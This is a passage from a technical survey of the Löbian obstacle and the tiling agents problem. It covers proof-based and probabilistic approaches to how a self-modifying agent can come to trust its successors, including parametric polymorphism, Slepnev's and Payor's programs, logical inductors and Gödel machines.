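S proves line 1. But line 2 is an instance of the reflection schema, and by Löb's theorem S proves it only if S already proves safe(b). The argument therefore works only for actions that S proves safe, so X can't use it to approve Y without examining Y's actions one by one.

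The problem arises if S refutes safe(b) for even one action b. To show that Y's rule keeps Y from taking b, X must show that S does not prove safe(b). Since S proves the negation, this amounts to proving Con(S), which S cannot do if it is consistent.

X needs S to be sound only about sentences of the form safe(b). If safe(b) is the claim that a disaster never happens, it is a Π₁ sentence, and S proves Con(S) → (□π → π) for every Π₁ sentence π. Con(S) is then the only extra premise X needs. If safe(b) is instead the claim that some task will eventually be finished, X needs the Σ₁-soundness of S. S proves neither its own consistency nor its own Σ₁-soundness.

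Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent chooses to keep it when building successors or modifying itself, so that the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. The rule "act only on proofs in S" fails to tile even if S is sound. In that case, the designer can see from outside S that Y is as safe as X would like, but X still refuses to hand over control to Y.

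The same obstacle arises if Y is X's future self. If X had to justify leaving itself switched on, it could not do so by pointing out that it will act only on proofs.

X could avoid the obstacle by working out every action Y will take and proving each one safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded this as cheating and, as Demski and colleagues explain, proposed a "Vingean Principle" for such results. Under this principle, X may be unable to predict what Y will do, so it has to base its trust on more abstract facts about Y. Without this condition, an agent could only build successors that it could already outthink.

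### Ever weaker successors

X can approve Y if Y uses a weaker system. In the tower of systems S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on from an earlier section, each system adds the reflection schema for the one before. If X uses S₂ and Y uses S₁, line 2 is an axiom of X's system, so X can approve Y. Y can then approve an agent that uses S.

If S is PA, that agent can still approve a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, because PA proves the reflection schema for any finite set of its own axioms. But every handover loses axioms and the theorems that depended on them, whereas we would expect a self-improving agent to build successors that can prove more than it can.

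Starting further up the tower only postpones this. An agent that uses Sₙ can allow for n handovers before a successor is left with S. An agent that uses S_ω, which has the axioms of every finite level, can give its successor Sₙ for any n, but that choice fixes the number of levels left. The designer would have to decide at the start how strong a system to trust, and each generation of agents would then have to use a weaker system than the last.

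### A system that trusts itself for κ steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave constructions in which successive agents share one system. One of these, due to Benja Fallenstein, goes by the name "parametric polymorphism". It adds to PA a new symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that the axioms do not specify. Call the new system PAκ. Besides the axioms of PA, it has for every sentence φ the axiom

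if κ > 0 and PAκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

So PAκ trusts its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by one.

This does not lead to a contradiction if PA is sound. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so every theorem of PAκ is true for κ = 0. When κ is 1, the new axioms say that theorems of PAκ are true for κ = 0, which we have just shown, so every theorem is true for κ = 1 as well. By induction, every theorem of PAκ is true for every κ. Since the theorems hold for κ = 0, PAκ cannot prove κ > 0, so it cannot derive the unrestricted schema that Löb's theorem rules out.

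To see how this helps, let each agent act for one step and then hand over. An agent may take an action only if PAκ proves that no disaster will happen in the next κ steps if it does. X can then reason about Y in PAκ:

- If κ is 0, there are no steps to worry about.
- If κ is more than 0, Y will act only on a proof in PAκ that no disaster happens in the κ steps after the handover. By the new axiom, no disaster happens in the κ − 1 steps after it.
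- X can check for itself that the step in which it hands over is safe. Together with Y's κ − 1 steps, that makes κ.

This is what X's rule requires, so X can approve Y, and Y can approve its own successor by the same argument. The proof system never gets weaker. Because the agents' theorem holds for every value of κ, we can conclude from outside the system that no disaster ever happens, which the agents themselves can't conclude.

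The method requires a goal that divides into steps. Suppose the agents must instead make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, and each would rather leave it to the next. This goal does not contain κ, so X can conclude from Y's rule only that if κ > 0, somebody eventually presses the button. That isn't enough for X to leave the button to Y, so X has to press it.

X is right to be cautious. If these agents could fully trust their successors' proofs, X would leave the button to Y, because Y acts only on a proof that somebody will press it. Y would leave it to the next agent for the same reason, and nobody would ever press it. This is the procrastination paradox. A designer who gave X unlimited trust in its successors would have to explain why the paradox did not follow.

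### Slepnev's successor problem

Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the difficulty to a small puzzle. Somebody either asks a program X whether it would like some chocolate, or gives it the source code of another program, Y, and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence.

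It's easy to write a winner. A program can say yes to chocolate and refuse all successors, or accept only successors that are exact copies of itself. But the second program would reject a copy that differed in some trivial detail. The interesting task is to write a winner that accepts a wide range of successors, including itself.

One natural attempt is a program X that accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, X is a winner, but it does not accept itself. Payor explains why in *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post on the puzzle. Let D be a program that refuses chocolate, so PA proves that D is not a winner. If PA proved that X is a winner, it would prove that X does not accept D, and therefore that PA does not prove "D is a winner". PA would then have proved its own consistency, Con(PA).

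Slepnev's next attempt copies the argument by which two FairBots cooperate. X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. Let a be the sentence "X accepts Y". A winner accepts only winners, so PA proves that if a is true and X is a winner, then Y is a winner. If PA proves a, it therefore also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", and X accepts Y. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □a → a and, by Löb's theorem, a. Y can be any program, so X accepts them all, including D.

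The version that works counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves:

for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't lose in n steps.

X accepts itself because the sentence is a tautology when Y = X. Slepnev assumes that PA is sound to show that X is a winner. X can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. Any Y that X accepts therefore can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps. Then Y can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on for any number of steps.

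PA does not prove that X is a winner. If it did, it would also prove that X rejects D, and therefore Con(PA), as before. X accepts itself after proving only that the handover brings it no closer to losing. Slepnev thought this condition made philosophical sense, but wasn't sure how the program was related to parametric polymorphism. The two are similar in that both replace "safe for ever" with "safe for n steps" and leave n open.

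The designer needs more than consistency. Suppose X uses the consistent but unsound theory T = PA + ¬Con(PA) in place of PA. T proves that T proves every sentence, so T proves that X accepts every program. T therefore also proves that X can hand over to itself any number of times before accepting D, and so can lose in any number of steps greater than one. The condition for accepting Y is then trivial except when n is 1, and X accepts any program that T proves will say yes to chocolate. One such program says yes to chocolate and accepts every successor. X accepts this program, which can then accept D, which refuses the chocolate.

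Wei Dai suggested a different rule to Slepnev by email. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y accepts chocolate and that Y accepts only programs that X would accept. If PA is sound, X would have accepted every later program in the line, so X is a winner. X also accepts itself. The drawback is that no successor can be more permissive than X. Slepnev found a program that his own rule accepts and Dai's rejects.

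### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's solution changes what X has to prove about a successor. The idea is not new, and Payor credits a version of it to a comment from 13 years earlier. Let us say that a program is *certified* if

- it says yes to chocolate, and
- for every successor that it accepts, S proves that the successor is certified.

The definition mentions itself, but only inside "S proves", so the diagonal lemma can supply a formula that fits it. One reader worried that several formulas might fit and that agents using different ones would not trust each other, but withdrew the objection because all such formulas are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

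Payor's program says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if S proves that Y is certified. To accept itself, it needs a proof that it is certified, and the only part that takes any work is this:

for every Y, if S proves that Y is certified, then S proves that Y is certified.

The program therefore accepts itself. The Löbian obstacle arose when inferring "its action is safe" from "the successor will have a proof that its action is safe". Payor's program only requires the second statement, so it doesn't need this inference.

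It also accepts every program that S proves to be a winner, and it accepts the earlier program that looks for such proofs. But it rejects some programs that seem just as safe. One such program accepts a successor when S proves that S proves that the successor is certified. To approve this program, S would have to go from "S proves that S proves it" to "S proves it", which is reflection again. Payor calls the solution brittle because it works only when the successor searches for proofs in the way the definition requires.

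To show that a certified program is a winner, we have to use the soundness of S once for each generation. S proves that the first successor is certified, so by soundness it is. That successor therefore accepts chocolate, and S proves that the next successor is certified, and so on. If S is T, then T can always prove the second part of the definition, because T proves that T proves everything. Payor's program then makes the same mistake as Slepnev's and accepts a program that accepts D.

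The programs of Slepnev, Dai and Payor all rely on the designer to judge whether S is sound. I think that is right, since X cannot judge this itself, but it means that if S is unsound at the start, no successor in the line will correct it.

### Rogers's proposal

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Rogers argues that the obstacle comes from treating an agent's reasoning as only symbol manipulation. The symbols of a formal system have no meaning of their own, so an agent that uses them to deal with its environment also needs a map from formulas to facts, and its conclusions are reliable only if that map is sound. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game. No proof in the system can rule out this kind of error. Rogers sees Löb's theorem as a roundabout way of reaching David Hume's point about induction, that logic alone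 cannot justify our expectations about the world.

Rogers concludes that every agent must simply believe that its map is sound. This "metalogical" belief is not an axiom of the system, since adding it would make the system inconsistent. An agent with this belief can apply it to a proof from any source, so it has as much reason to rely on a successor's proofs as on its own. The agent should be less than certain of the belief, test it, and revise the map or the logic when a conclusion turns out to be wrong.

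A commenter raised two objections. One was that the belief only moves the agent one level up the tower. An agent that uses a system L and also believes that L is sound can trust agents that use L, but it can't trust any agent with the same additional belief, including itself. Rogers answered that this doesn't matter if the successor must act on proofs in L, because the first agent then only has to trust those proofs, whatever else the successor believes.

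The other objection was that Rogers had not described a different agent. Even if X keeps a map from formulas to facts "in its back pocket", Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument still applies, because X's rule requires a proof in S that the handover is safe, and X still has no such proof. Rogers agreed that the agent's reasoning does not change, and said the difference is that we no longer require it to prove that its map is sound. The commenter replied that the agent is then the same as before and still refuses to hand over.

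Later in the exchange, Rogers accepted the theorems but rejected the definition of trust they were based on, arguing that a definition under which an agent can't trust itself must be faulty. The commenter thought the definition was right, because the question is whether the agent will rely on a successor for something important.

Rogers is right that an agent doesn't need a soundness proof to use a proof that somebody has shown it. The principle of explicit reflection, discussed earlier, already lets S justify this. But X has to decide before Y has found any proofs, and X will decide differently only if its designer changes its rule. The designer could let X hand over whenever S proves that the successor acts only on proofs in S. X would then accept a copy of itself, and the line of successors would be safe if S is sound and the later successors follow the same rule. This is close to Payor's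 solution, and it puts Rogers's belief about soundness in the rule that connects proofs to actions.

Ahrenbach's 2024 paper proposes changing the agent's axioms instead. The standard logics of knowledge and belief break down for an agent that can form self-referential sentences, so the paper suggests weaker, "Löb-safe" axioms. These can let an agent reflect on its beliefs without believing everything. But as long as D1, D2 and D3 hold for belief, Löb's theorem also holds, and a consistent agent cannot believe "if I believe φ, then φ" for any φ it does not already believe, whatever its other axioms. If Y has the same beliefs as X, this is the sentence that X wanted.

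### Probabilities that describe themselves

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not extend to agents that reason with probabilities. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* to what extent such an agent can describe its own beliefs.

They consider a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about P. Their reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b,

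if a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

P can assign probability 1 to statements that give its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not to statements that give them exactly. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2".

- If P(G) were below 1/2, P would be certain of that. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
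- If P(G) were above 1/2, P would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- So P(G) is exactly 1/2. P is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower range, but it gives only probability 1/2 to the sentence that P(G) is below 1/2.

P leaves uncertain only whether P(G) is below 1/2 by an infinitely small amount. In ordinary logic, a sentence like G would produce a contradiction.

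Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that such a P exists. Their proof doesn't show how to compute P, and Demski and colleagues count this against any result that relies on it.

The infinitely small gap also matters for trust. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", and suppose X and its successor both have the beliefs P. If X learns only that its successor gives G a probability of at least 1/2, then X has learned that G is false and gives it probability 0. X therefore can't always follow the rule of giving a sentence at least probability p when it learns that its successor does. The rule fails for some exact values of p, even though P describes itself almost perfectly.

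### Logical inductors and their later selves

The logical inductors from the previous section avoid this with a gradual threshold. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues introduced them in *Logical Induction* (2016). Logical inductors can be run, though very slowly.

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors relates an inductor's beliefs today to its beliefs on some later day. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, today's inductor gives φ a probability of at least about p. It can do this without calculating the later probability or how the later inductor will reach it. X could not have this kind of trust in Y's proofs.

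The theorem weights the supposition according to the later probability. Probabilities well above p count fully, those just above p count in part, and those at or below p don't count. A sharp threshold is vulnerable to a sentence like G because the slightest change in the sentence's probability can switch the weight between zero and full. With a sloping threshold, a small change in probability changes the weight only slightly.

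The result holds because a trader could otherwise exploit the inductor. Suppose the inductor repeatedly undervalued sentences when their later prices would be high. A trader could buy a combination of bets that gained from this mistake and sell it once the later prices were known. It would make more and more money while risking only a limited amount, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. For a similar reason, if S is consistent, the inductor comes to assign high probability to S having no proof of a contradiction up to any length that a program can calculate, however fast that length grows from day to day. It learns this because no contradiction turns up, without proving Con(S).

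The self-trust theorem describes long-run behavior but does not say how long it takes to get there. In the comments on *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor notes that an inductor's probabilities can still be "ungrounded", because the theory guarantees only that bad influences do finite damage over infinite time. X might have to decide about its successor while that damage is still occurring. X also has to choose an action, and a market can misjudge an action indefinitely if the agent never takes it, as with the rich trader in the 5-and-10 problem.

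### Successors of an agent that maximises expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues drop the requirement of a safety proof. Their agents choose by expected utility, and one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to do so. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a human and an AI system. The paper presents its theorems as mathematical sketches.

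The argument begins with the version of updateless decision theory in which an agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every observation it might make. The argument also assumes a fair world, so a policy that includes rewriting the agent is worth the same as one that produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

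This success is easy because the agent has already worked out everything it will do, so it doesn't have to trust a successor. A realistic agent has to make some of its decisions as they arise, as the Vingean Principle requires.

An older version of the theory chooses one action at a time, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate its own choices. In one example, somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again and tells it that this is the second time. The agent gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 dollars if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it probably pressed red before, it should press red now, so it can end up with 5 dollars when it could have had 10. This would give the agent a good reason to modify itself.

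Their first theorem for this version assumes that such problems do not arise. They find this unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem lets the agent reason about decisions it has not made yet, knowing that it will choose the action with the highest expected utility but not which action that will be. The theorem also restricts each self-modification to a single future choice and forbids one modification from forcing another.

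The argument depends most on an assumption the paper calls "Faith in Joint Argmax". The agent must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option available, without knowing which option that is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and acknowledges that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean Principle.

A proof-based agent could trust its successor if it could assume that whatever the successor proves is true. Here the agent can trust its later self because it assumes that its later choices will be as good as the best available. Unlike the first assumption, the second doesn't lead to a contradiction through Löb's theorem, but making either assumption gives no reason to think that it holds for a particular agent.

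A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, considers the case where the assumption is only approximately true. If the agent may underrate its later choice by up to ε, no self-modification looks better to it than the best alternative by more than ε. For this apparent advantage to disappear, ε has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly over all possible self-modifications. The result does not show that any learning agent achieves this.

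Demski and colleagues would like to base a full version on logical inductors, but these do not yet support a suitable form of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to at the start, when an inductor's beliefs are almost arbitrary.

### Testing successors, and leaving one level alone

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite will earn more expected utility than continuing to search. The machine takes as given its designer's axioms about the hardware, the environment and the utility function, so it can make bad rewrites if those axioms are wrong. If the new code will also act on proofs in the same system, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces the proofs with tests. It is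 a coding agent that edits its own code, runs each new version on programming benchmarks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The later Huxley–Gödel Machine is similar, but chooses which version to modify next by how well that version's descendants have performed. Neither needs a sound proof system, but a benchmark score is evidence only about tasks like those in the benchmark. A version that scores well could still fail on other tasks or approve a bad successor later.

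In both of these newer machines, the language model that writes the code stays the same while the program around it changes. Some people think a similar division could avoid the Löbian obstacle. If some level of the system, such as the learning algorithm, never changes, the system never has to approve a replacement for that level. The levels above it could still become very capable, and the designers could try to show from outside that the whole system ends up with the properties they want. Most current machine learning already has this structure, because training changes a network's parameters but not the training algorithm.

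Demski answers that a fixed learning algorithm may produce a system that isn't fixed. We don't know how to rule out that a trained system contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Working out what the algorithm would converge to isn't enough, because an interesting system would take too long to converge. But Demski doesn't defend the original obstacle as the right problem to work on. He has lost interest in proving that every action is safe, and now expects more from probabilistic results about a system as a whole.

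Using a fixed proof system helps only if the agent doesn't have to justify it. In the original problem, agent X and its successor Y used the same proof system, S, but X still couldn't approve Y because X's rule required a proof that Y's future proofs would be right. If the designer makes the handover automatic, X no longer needs that proof, but the designer has to decide whether S is sound.
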